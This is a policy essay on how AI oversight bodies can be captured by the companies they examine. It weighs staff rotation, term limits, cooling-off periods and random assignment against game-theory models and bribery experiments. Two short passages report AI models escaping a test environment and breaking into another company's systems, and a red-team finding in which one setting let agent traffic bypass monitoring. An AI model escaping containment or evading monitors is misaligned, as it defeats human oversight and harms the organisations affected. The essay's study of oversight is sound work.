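# Staff rotation, term limits and outside social ties as defenses against capture of AI oversight bodies

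## How overseers of AI companies can be captured, and the staffing rules proposed against it

An AI oversight body is any organisation that tests, audits or regulates the companies that build AI models. Oversight bodies in any industry can drift toward the interests of the firms they examine. Social scientists call this drift capture and have studied it for more than fifty years. Some remedies change how people are appointed to an oversight body, how long they serve, where they may work afterwards and what ties they have outside the industry, without changing the body's legal powers. Auditing, banking supervision and nuclear safety already use some of these remedies, but for AI they are mostly proposals.

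As of late 2026, four kinds of organisation oversee AI companies. Government institutes test models and report what they find. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), relies on companies to share details voluntarily and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Regulators have legal powers. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine companies that break it. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine models and safeguards by agreement with the developer. They reach their own conclusions but cannot make the developer act on them. Commercial auditors, which may be accounting firms, law firms or security testers, give an opinion on whether a company meets a standard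 or keeps its own promises. Their market is about to grow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December. These pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

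### What counts as capture

An overseer is captured when its judgments shift toward the interests of the company it oversees and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture for policy as a whole as an outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. Under this definition, a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry's help is not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies lobbied for.

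The same two-part test applies to a single audit but is hard to use there. A mild report on a model might mean that the company pressured the evaluator, that the model is safe, or that the evaluator honestly missed something. To tell these apart, one would need to know what the same evaluator would have written without the company's influence, which nobody can observe.

The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory holds that established firms seek strict rules to keep rivals out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that AI would face weak rules or none, and only three discussed effects on competition. The main concern with evaluators and auditors is also leniency.

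Capture may be a worse problem in AI than in slower industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. The first two compound each other because an overseer's knowledge of a model soon goes out of date, and the developer is usually the best source for updating it.

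Control by a government is a different problem, though the two can overlap. CAISI officials have been drawn into reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News, and some critics fear that the center's findings could be muted in deference to the tech industry. An administration that suppresses a finding for its own reasons is interfering politically, but if it is passing on what the companies want, that is capture.

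### Four routes to it

Wei and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms of industry influence. Companies can engage with policymakers personally, through advocacy or procedural obstruction. They can shape incentives through donations and gifts, private threats, or the revolving door (people moving between government and industry in either direction). They can shape what officials know by setting the agenda, releasing information selectively or overwhelming them with it. Three cultural mechanisms depend on group identity, relationship networks and status. In the last four, companies influence policymakers indirectly, through academics, private bodies such as auditors, the public or the media.

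Much of this list concerns the writing of laws. An advertising campaign may stop a bill, but it is unlikely to change what an evaluator writes about a monitoring system. For the people who do the examining, the list boils down to four routes: payment and funding, hopes of a future job, dependence on the company for information and access, and friendship or shared outlook. (Fear of a lawsuit is arguably a fifth. Charnock and colleagues would deal with it by contract, through a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work, and staffing rules have little to do with it.)

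The most familiar route to capture is payment, since the company under audit commonly chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that the fee should never depend on the result, but they do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still believe that the next contract depends on the result. In other fields, a common safeguard is to treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. This is hard to apply in AI because there are so few clients. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but they would prefer a way of paying auditors that avoids direct dependence on the audited company.

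An evaluator who hopes to work at a company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now, even if nobody has offered or discussed a job. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much the revolving door currently matters in AI, though several expected it to matter more once there are rules to interpret. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. People use "revolving door" both for former officials using old contacts, as in that case, and for overseers going easy on a company before they leave, which is much harder to see from outside.

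Depending on a company for information can bias an overseer's judgment in two ways. The overseer may go easy on the company to keep access, or may simply believe an account based on what the company chose to share. Even when a company invites investigators in, it can keep control of much of the evidence. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. These limits do not imply that the investigators softened their findings.

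The literature uses the term cultural capture for capture through friendship and shared outlook, because people tend to adopt the views of those they know, admire or see as part of their own group. Experts raised status in seven of the seventeen interviews, and one said that AI auditors are invited to the same events as people in the industry. None of them suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as the legal scholar James Kwak described among financial regulators. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when there was hardly any AI regulation to enforce.

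### What counts of industry influence can show

In Wei and colleagues' study, agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. It is easy to read too much into these counts. The interviewees worked in government, academia and civil society, the sample was not random, and the interviewer showed them a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered most. The counts therefore measure which mechanisms informed outsiders had in mind. Most of these experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it was.

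Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most of them published around global AI summits and the negotiation of the EU AI Act between 2023 and 2025. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing law, such as disregarding privacy or copyright rules. Only 10 were revolving-door cases: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France.

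The data can't show that the revolving door is a minor matter, or that staffing rules are therefore aimed at the wrong target, because the frequencies depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that the researchers' own group had put together with capture in mind, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the hand-collected articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. Lobbying appeared in 40% and 3%, so its frequency in the sample is a poor measure of how common it is.

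The labelling was also a matter of judgment. Two researchers read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a reasonable method, but another pair of readers could well have reached a total noticeably different from 249.

A more basic limit for anyone interested in evaluators and auditors is that journalists report on a minister who joins a startup, but not on an evaluator who deletes a worrying paragraph or one who could have deleted it and did not. The articles also lack a denominator, such as the number of officials who could have moved to industry but did not. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. The study is better read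 as a catalogue of capture methods that journalists have noticed.

### The rules and the routes they block

Staff rotation moves individual overseers to a different company or post after a set time, on the theory that familiarity takes time to grow. Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law that followed the Enron accounting scandal, requires rotation of the partner who leads a financial audit, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) discussed this rule early on as a precedent for AI audits. Firm rotation replaces the whole auditing organisation, which also sets an end date for the contract the auditor might otherwise want to protect.

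A fixed term is an appointment with a set end date. If the term is renewable, the overseer has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A non-renewable term removes that reason, but the overseer will need another job when it ends, and the companies being overseen may be the best employers available.

A cooling-off period is meant to address that last problem. For some time after leaving a job, a person may not work for a company they oversaw, or may not audit a company that employed them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. The rule delays the reward but doesn't remove it, so its effectiveness depends on how long the delay is and how many people will still take a job that carries such a restriction.

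Two further rules use chance. Random selection, or sortition, picks members by lot from a pool, as with juries, so that nobody can pack the body with friends. Random assignment uses a lot to match each company with an overseer from a list of qualified ones. This directly counters the habit of shopping for a lenient auditor, provided that the company cannot reject the overseer it is assigned.

Social embedding gives overseers professional and personal ties outside the industry, so their standing does not depend on the people they examine. For example, an evaluator with a university post and colleagues in public health can earn respect, and perhaps find work, elsewhere.

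| Rule | Route it is meant to block | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rotation | Friendship and shared outlook | Payment; future jobs; information, where a newcomer depends on the company more |
| Firm rotation | Friendship; the hope of keeping the client | Future jobs; information, with the same newcomer's problem |
| Fixed term | Friendship; if non-renewable, pressure over reappointment | Future jobs, which loom larger near the end; information |
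| Cooling-off period | Future jobs | Payment; information; friendship |
| Random selection | Friendship, when it decides who gets appointed | Information, above all if the people chosen are not experts; future jobs |
| Random assignment | Payment, when the company picks its auditor | Future jobs; information; an outlook that the whole pool shares |
| Social embedding | Friendship and shared outlook | Payment; information; future jobs, in part |

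None of the seven staffing rules stops overseers from depending on the company for information, and some increase that dependence. Charnock and colleagues accept this drawback of rotation, since each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems afresh. Better access has to be secured in other ways, for example through a contract or statute that entitles the overseer to information.

One way to get that access is through an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. Despite the similar name, this is close to the opposite of social embedding. Working among the company's staff every day gives the overseer more information, but daily contact also tends to foster friendship and a shared outlook. Charnock et al. still favour a continuous presence, but they acknowledge the risk to independence and suggest that the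 evaluator's colleagues outside the company review the findings periodically.

### Where the expertise comes from

All of these rules depend on a supply of people who can do the work. The people best able to examine a frontier model mostly learned how in or near the companies that build such models, and no choice among the rules removes that difficulty.

Overseers can need very specific knowledge of a company's systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several flaws. In one, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR said that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Under a strict rotation rule, somebody else would do the next test and would start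 without most of this knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator needs expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's to judge whether a company's methods for aligning its models will work on more capable ones. Few people have that expertise, and many of them work for the companies.

Choosing overseers from outside the companies only partly solves the problem, because it is hard to find an expert with no stake at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent article calling for science-based AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies in the industry. People who design audit rules have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and could expect more work if the proposal succeeded, though that doesn't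 make the proposal wrong.

Financial interests further reduce the pool of eligible auditors. Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these people could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit, while requiring others on the team only to disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, someone who has recently left a frontier company could serve as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They concede that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Signing would make the lead auditor accountable for the audit but would not give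 them the subcontractor's knowledge.

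## What models of repeated favors and learning predict

No court would enforce a deal between a company and an overseer for a softer report. The company can only hint that it will return the favor, and the overseer has to decide whether to believe it. Economists who study capture have mostly argued that the overseer believes the hint because the company will need the overseer again, and so has a reason to keep its word. If that is right, separating the company and the overseer should stop the exchange, which is the basic argument for staff rotation.

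### The favor game

Suppose a company and an overseer meet once a round, say at a yearly audit. The overseer has found something awkward and can soften the finding. If the overseer does so, the company gains b and the overseer loses c, which covers the work of concealment, the risk of exposure and a bad conscience. Afterwards the company can repay the overseer with something worth r. To keep the algebra simple, assume the company gives up exactly as much as the overseer gains from the repayment. Nothing forces the company to repay, but if it doesn't, this overseer will never soften a finding for it again.

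The overseer plays along only if r is at least c. The company has to weigh r against the future. Let d be the discount factor (what a gain of 1 next round is worth today) multiplied by the chance that the same pair meets again. A company that pays gives up r now and keeps a gain of b − r in every later round, and that stream is worth d(b − r)/(1 − d) today. Paying makes sense if the stream is worth at least r, which simplifies to r ≤ db. So the company can credibly promise at most db, while the overseer wants at least c. Some repayment satisfies both of them only if

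d ≥ c/b.

If b = 10 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 20% chance that the overseer is reassigned each round, d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The company can credibly promise up to 7.6 and the overseer needs only 4, so the exchange holds. If the chance of reassignment is 70%, d is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The company can then credibly promise at most 2.85, so the exchange collapses.

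The break-even point is a reassignment chance of about 58%, at which the average overseer examines the same company fewer than two times. A more ordinary rotation rule, with yearly audits and a 20% chance of reassignment, would keep overseers with a company for five years on average. Higher stakes raise the break-even point. If a clean report saves a company from delaying a major product, b might be 100 instead of 10, and the chance of reassignment would then have to exceed 95%. That amounts to random assignment, with a new draw for nearly every examination.

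Raising the overseer's cost, c, helps by raising the threshold. If personal liability for signed findings doubled c to 8, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and the 20% rule that failed before would be enough.

All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If a rule instead moves everyone after exactly five years, the company has no reason to repay favors in the fifth year, so the overseer has no reason to soften anything. The fourth year then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier year. In theory, any known end date, however distant, prevents the exchange. Real people are unlikely to reason that far back, and cooperating despite a known end date may still be rational. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, cites earlier game theory in which cooperation survives a known end date because the players are unsure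 about each other. He also thinks that a sense of honor or social custom can sustain short relationships.

Meeting the threshold only makes favors possible. At any value of d, there is also an equilibrium in which the overseer never softens and the company never pays, because neither gains by being the only one to change. Laboratory bribery games have tested whether people who could trade favors actually do so.

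### Where the argument for rotation came from

Tirole's model has three levels. A principal cannot watch an agent directly, so it hires a supervisor to report on what the agent does. Shareholders, auditors and firms fit this pattern, as do governments, defense departments and contractors. As long as every payment is visible, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat salary, and the supervisor has nothing to gain by lying. A flat salary may no longer keep the supervisor honest if the agent can make hidden transfers to the supervisor. Tirole thinks these transfers usually aren't money, because money leaves evidence. His examples include workers who keep the peace for a foreman who covers for them, and contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with.

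Repetition makes the hidden side of the bargain enforceable, so Tirole concludes that long relationships have drawbacks as well as benefits. He recommends making supervisors change agents fairly often. His evidence is what he calls casual observation of France's mobile corps of senior civil servants, the use of outside consultants, and anonymous peer review, where author and referee in effect meet only once. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, since a firm may, for example, hire consultants for their expertise. Tirole also notes that consultants are expensive and often get limited access to information.

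### When the successor knows

Rotation lowers d because a company that cheats one overseer can start over with the next, unless the next overseer has heard about the cheating.

The exchange collapsed in the earlier case with 70% reassignment, but it can survive if successors sometimes learn that the company failed to repay a favor. Say there is a 20% chance of this at each handover, and a successor who knows will not deal with the company. The company's bad reputation then lasts another round if the pair stays together, or if the pair splits and the successor finds out, so d becomes 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.418. This is just above 0.4, so the exchange is possible again. A chance of a little over 17% would be enough.

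Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation if someone who cheats one partner is punished by others. He also gave an example in which cooperation lasts even though each person knows only what has happened to them personally. If someone cheats in that example, their partner starts cheating others, who do the same, and cooperation eventually breaks down for everyone, including the first cheat. Fear of this contagion deters people from cheating. According to *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of lecture notes on game theory, Glenn Ellison strengthened the result in 1994. He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a randomly matched prisoner's dilemma however large the gain from cheating or the loss from being cheated, and that his equilibria survive occasional mistakes.

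The contagion results may not carry over well to overseers, because they concern players in symmetrical positions who all stay in the game indefinitely, while a company outlasts most of the people who examine it. An evaluator also seems unlikely to punish one AI company because another broke a corrupt promise. But the simpler version, in which colleagues talk, assumes very little, and the specialists able to examine frontier AI companies are few enough to know one another. Rotating them among the same small group of companies may therefore do less to prevent capture than the basic favor game implies.

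If the company deals with the whole organisation, rotating individuals has no effect. An audit firm hopes to have its contract renewed, whoever leads the audit. A government institute may value continued access to models, or simply freedom from public criticism. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, list public silence about an agency's management among the ways an industry can reward the agency. Every successor inherits the relationship, so d goes back to 0.95 even if the staff change every month. Replacing the whole audit firm would lower d, but a country with only one AI institute has no such option.

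*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. The agency, the firm and the political authority above them all last indefinitely. In the model, the regulation needed to keep the agency from colluding becomes less efficient over time, so an ageing agency can do its job badly even if nobody takes a favor. This decline depends on how long the institutions have dealt with each other, which hiring new staff does not reset.

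### When the reward comes after the job

Rotation helps least when the company repays a favor with a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show this with a model of extreme staff rotation, in which every expert makes one report on the company and then leaves the agency for good.

In each period, a company wants permission to produce something that may be unsafe, and an expert looks for evidence of danger. The expert can't invent evidence but can sometimes hide it, at a cost. If the authority sees no evidence, it lets production go ahead. The company may then hire the expert at more than the market wage. Although the two will never meet again at the agency, the company has a reason to be generous, because future experts can see which experts it hired and what they had reported. If the company stops rewarding lenient experts, later ones will report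 everything they find.

Capture in this model requires the company's discount factor to be at least as large as the cost of hiding evidence divided by, roughly, the company's average gain per period from concealment. This condition closely resembles d ≥ c/b, but it does not include the chance that the same two people meet again. With De Chiara and Schwarz's illustrative values, the threshold is about 0.23, so even a fairly impatient company could sustain the arrangement. At a discount factor of 0.95, the company could credibly offer a wage premium of about 3, six times the expert's cost of hiding the evidence.

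Secret bribes do not work in this model because the next expert cannot see whether the company paid the last one. The company therefore gains nothing by paying, and experts know that. (Experts could tell their successors, but De Chiara and Schwarz find that this can rescue the arrangement only if sending the message costs nothing, and putting a bribe in writing is dangerous.) So rotation protects well against secret repayment but poorly against public repayment such as a job, which also has an innocent explanation, that the company wanted the person's skills. Brezis and Weiss (1997) similarly treat jobs after office as an implicit bribe in societies where firms cannot safely pay open ones.

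In the model, the company pays the premium after every favorable report, including honest ones, because future experts cannot tell which earlier experts hid something and which found nothing. This makes capture hard to spot from hiring records.

A ban on industry jobs would stop this form of capture, but it would also waste expertise and might force the agency to pay more to attract good people. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, under which experts may join the industry only if they reported evidence against the company. An expert who conceals evidence is then barred from the job that was meant to be the reward. For the same reason, De Chiara and Schwarz would make cooling-off periods longer after favorable reports than after unfavorable ones.

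The conditional ban is clever but would be hard to apply to AI evaluations. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, reports are either damaging or empty, and experts cannot fabricate findings. But a red team nearly always finds something, so evaluators could remain eligible for company jobs by reporting a trivial flaw and leaving out a serious one. De Chiara and Schwarz also point out that if the company can influence how safe its product is, a conditional ban gives it a reason to invest less in safety, because unfavorable reports let it hire more of the experts it wants.

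### Reducing what a softened finding is worth

Staff rotation affects d, whereas Laffont and Tirole deal mainly with b. In their model, Congress pays a regulated monopoly without knowing whether its costs are high or low. An agency sometimes learns the firm's costs, and can then either prove them to Congress or claim to have learned nothing. A low-cost firm profits from Congress's ignorance, so it would be willing to pay the agency for its silence.

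Congress can counter the firm's favors by rewarding the agency for reporting bad news. The reward can be smaller than the firm's whole stake, because a hidden favor such as a dinner or a future job typically costs the firm more than it is worth to the official. If the firm stands to gain 10 from silence and has to spend 2 for every 1 that reaches the agency, a reward of 5 is enough. Laffont and Tirole take this waste as given, while Martimort tries to derive such costs from repeated dealings and the institutions around them. On this view one could think of rotation as making favors more expensive to deliver, so that a smaller reward would be enough.

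Congress also reduces what the firm stands to gain from capture by offering it weaker incentives to cut costs. A low-cost firm then gains less by passing for a high-cost one, but the industry becomes less efficient. An AI regulator could do something similar by attaching modest, graduated consequences to bad findings, such as a short delay and a required repair. Companies would then have less reason to court the evaluator, but also less reason to fear a bad finding.

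Social embedding relies on outside ties, but pressure from a rival group may not cancel the company's. Laffont and Tirole model a regulated firm and environmentalists who want it to produce less. Both groups gain when Congress stays ignorant, the firm because it keeps its profit and the environmentalists because a badly informed Congress orders less output. As long as the firm is indispensable, better-organised environmentalists raise its profit, though they may hurt the firm if Congress can shut it down. The agency in this model can only hide information, so an outside group distorts its reports only if the group benefits from something staying hidden. Ties to people who want full disclosure would not distort reports in this way, so it would help to find out whether an outside community wants full disclosure before anchoring an evaluator in it.

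### Why job prospects can make overseers work harder

The promise of an industry job can work as a bribe, but it may also give regulators a reason to become good at overseeing. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) argues that regulators who hope to move to industry will build up their qualifications, which can make them better regulators in the meantime. They may also regulate more aggressively to show the firm how capable they are. Che also finds that a government might want to tolerate some collusion. A regulator who hopes to sell silence must first find something worth hiding, so the hope encourages closer monitoring, and the attempted sale sometimes falls through.

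The last argument is hard to recommend to an AI safety institute, because relying on some corrupt bargains to fail looks reckless when the evaluator has found a dangerous capability. The signalling argument is more plausible, and it depends on what the hiring company can observe and what it wants from a hire. A company that needs someone to fix its safeguards will notice the evaluator who broke them, while one that mainly wants to reward friends will look for something else. Che's paper and De Chiara and Schwarz's can therefore both be right about different employers, or about different jobs at the same employer. Career records could show which effect is larger.

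Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, defends long relationships for another reason. A utility that builds a power station depends on regulators letting it earn the money back over many years. Salant finds that when managers and regulators serve limited terms that begin and end together, firms have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and revolving doors can strengthen that incentive if each side's behavior depends on what happened before, as in the favor game, though here the favors serve the public.

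AI oversight has favors of this kind too. A company may volunteer an embarrassing log to an evaluator because it expects fair treatment and will be dealing with the same person next year. The company gains little and risks a lot, so this trust probably needs a high d, and rotation lowers d for these exchanges as well as for corrupt ones.

### How long a term should be

In the favor game, an overseer is as competent on the first day as in the tenth year, so the shortest possible stay is always best. A second, even simpler model includes learning. In this model, an overseer's value in any year is skill multiplied by independence, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best term is the one with the highest average value per year. The numbers in the table are invented.

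| Year | Independence | Skill, slow start | Average value if the term ends here | Skill, good handover | Average value if the term ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.509 | 0.86 | **0.809** |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.574 | 0.90 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.606 | 0.92 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | **0.614** | 0.93 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.606 | 0.94 | 0.727 |

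With a slow start, the first year is worth 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40 and the second 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62, so the two-year average is 0.509. Extending the term raises the average as long as the added year is worth more than the average so far. The fifth year, at 0.644, still raises it and the sixth, at 0.564, lowers it, so a five-year term gives the highest average. When a good handover lets newcomers start at 0.80, the third year lowers the average, so a two-year term is best.

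The choice between four, five and six years makes little difference in the slow-start case, where the averages differ by less than 0.01. The handover raises the best achievable average by about a third, and even a five-year term with a good handover (0.759) easily beats every term without one. A two-year term without the handover does much worse, averaging 0.509. A proposal to rotate evaluators every two years is therefore incomplete unless it explains how newcomers will learn the company's systems. The experience of audit firms gives some idea of how well that can go.

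The best term length also depends on how harmful losing independence is. Multiplying skill by independence treats a 10% loss of either as equally harmful. If a biased evaluator is more dangerous than an ignorant one, because people trust its clean report, one could square independence to give it more weight. The best terms then shorten to four years and one year.

The independence column is based on the assumption that familiarity gradually erodes an overseer's judgment. If the search for a next job were the cause instead, independence would be high in the early years and fall as the exit approached. Shorter terms would then mean more exits, and each overseer would spend a larger share of their time looking for the next employer. The skill columns are just as uncertain for AI. Where a company rebuilds its systems every year, a veteran's knowledge becomes outdated and the gap between veteran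 and newcomer narrows, which favors shorter terms.

Handovers also have a drawback that the table leaves out. A colleague who explains a company's monitoring system to a newcomer can also explain which findings the company likes to see softened and how it treats people who oblige. Good handovers make successors more skilled, but may also make them more likely to hear about past favors, and a chance of only about 17% was enough to bring the exchange of favors back. Written handovers that a third person reads would pass on the technical knowledge with less of the information about favors.

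## Experiments with rotated officials and randomly assigned inspectors

In the favor game, rotation works because the company and the overseer are unlikely to meet again. But in many experiments, strangers trust and repay each other even when they meet only once. When the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive posts in 1998, nobody had clear evidence that it would reduce corruption.

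### A bribery game with and without rotation

In the first experiment on the question, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), students at the University of Bonn played firms and public officials. In each round, the firm could offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers (the game's currency) or nothing. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, whether or not the official accepted. The official received triple the amount of any accepted bribe, so 6 talers from the firm became 18. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds would have had about a 9% chance of ending this way.

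Last, the official chooses between option X, which is honest, and option Y. Compared with X, option Y gives the firm 20 talers more and the official 6 talers less, and it takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Their total loss of 48 talers always exceeds the combined gain of the firm and the official.

| | Official chooses X (honest) | Official chooses Y (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
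| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Official accepts a bribe of 6 | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

The official earns 6 talers more by choosing X, whatever the bribe. An official who cares only about money and will never see the firm again should therefore keep the bribe and choose X. A firm that expects this should offer nothing. If the same official and firm keep dealing with each other, the official has a reason to do what the firm wants, because a disappointed firm can stop paying.

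Abbink compared two versions of the game, each lasting 30 rounds. In one, 18 firms and 18 officials stayed in the same pairs throughout. In the other, a computer re-matched 54 students before every round, and nobody knew who their partner was. Each firm met only three different officials, but the students did not know this and probably imagined a larger pool.

Rotation cut the average bribe offered from 2.93 talers to 1.65, a fall of 44%. Officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds with fixed pairs and in 14.3% with rotation, a fall of two thirds. They refused bribes about as often as before, but those who received an offer were less likely to do anything in return.

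The fixed pairs traded favors even though they knew the game would end after round 30, so a known end date is weak protection by itself.

Rotated firms still offered an average of 1.20 talers more after an official had done them a favor than after an honest decision, although they would probably face someone else next. With fixed pairs, the difference was 3.43 talers. The firms seem to have treated one official's behavior as a clue about the others. An AI company might likewise conclude from one lenient evaluator that the whole institute is lenient.

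Abbink took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to the two versions. This weakness probably matters little for an effect this large, because the software was the same and the instructions differed only in how they described the matching.

### Later experiments agree less

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, compared fixed and changing pairs of officials and firms in both countries. In both, officials were more likely to keep a bribe and give nothing in return when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, while Chinese firms did not significantly reduce theirs. The difference suggests that bribers' expectations vary from place to place, though the result doesn't prove that rotation had no effect on Chinese firms.

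*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who were committed to returning the favor if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In Abbink's game, rotation reduced offers and left refusals unchanged. It makes sense that offers did not fall in the 2020 study, since a firm has less to fear from a stranger who can't take the money and do nothing. It is more surprising that firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted, but Fišar and colleagues find this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better-paying options more often but still make mistakes.

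If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, an oversight body can't judge a rotation policy by counting attempts to influence its staff, because companies might try as often as before but succeed less often.

A Czech experiment, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), found more bribery with rotation than without it, the opposite of Abbink's result. It also varied the number of rounds between rotations, a choice anyone designing a real rotation rule has to make, and the interval made no difference. Because the experimenters had modified the bribery game, the result doesn't overturn Abbink's, but it shows that the benefit of rotation may depend on details of the design.

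All these games have a single official. Many real systems have two layers of checking, and Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, built a game for that case. A firm reports its emissions, a private verifier checks the report, and a government official can pay to check it again. A false report succeeds only if the verifier covers for the firm and the official doesn't look. When the experimenters rotated both verifiers and officials, firms and verifiers became significantly more truthful than in groups that stayed together. Rotating only the verifiers, or only the officials, had no such effect. (An earlier presentation of the experiment, *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (2014), had credited rotating officials alone with some effect, so the boundary between the treatments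 is not very firm.)

AI oversight is developing the same two layers wherever a private auditor examines a company and a public agency reads the auditor's report. A rule that rotates auditors may achieve less than its drafters hope if the company keeps the same contact at the agency for years.

### What students and cash bribes leave out

Abbink's students earned an average of about 18 euros each for an hour and a half. They sat in separate cubicles and never learned who their partners were, so they had no chance to become friends or adopt a firm's outlook. The instructions did not mention bribery, which may have made the harmful option easier to choose. These games test whether rotation breaks up deals, but not whether it prevents the slow change of outlook that people usually worry about in an evaluator who has spent three years with one company.

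The bribes in the game are also unusually clear. The official sees an amount, knows what the firm wants in return and knows that Y hurts other people. An AI evaluator is more likely to have a pleasant working relationship with the company, a vague prospect of a job there and real doubt about how serious a finding is. That doubt makes it easier to go along with the company, because the evaluator can sincerely see the decision as a matter of judgment.

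Like the basic favor game, Abbink's experiment leaves out talk among colleagues and the time newcomers need to learn, which makes rotation look better than it would in practice. Abbink says an administration would have to weigh the drop in corruption against training costs, lost familiarity and perhaps higher salaries, none of which the game includes. The experiment also re-matches participants after every decision, far more often than any ordinary rotation rule would. The experiments therefore make it plausible that repeated contact helps people trade favors, but the two-thirds fall in harmful decisions can't be used to predict the effect of rotation in a real agency.

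### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A much more realistic test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of running these audits.

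Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to hold suitable degrees and renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. Gujarat already required rotation, since no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

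The three-year limit could not fix this because the plant also chose the next auditor. An audit firm known for leniency could lose one client because of the limit and gain another.

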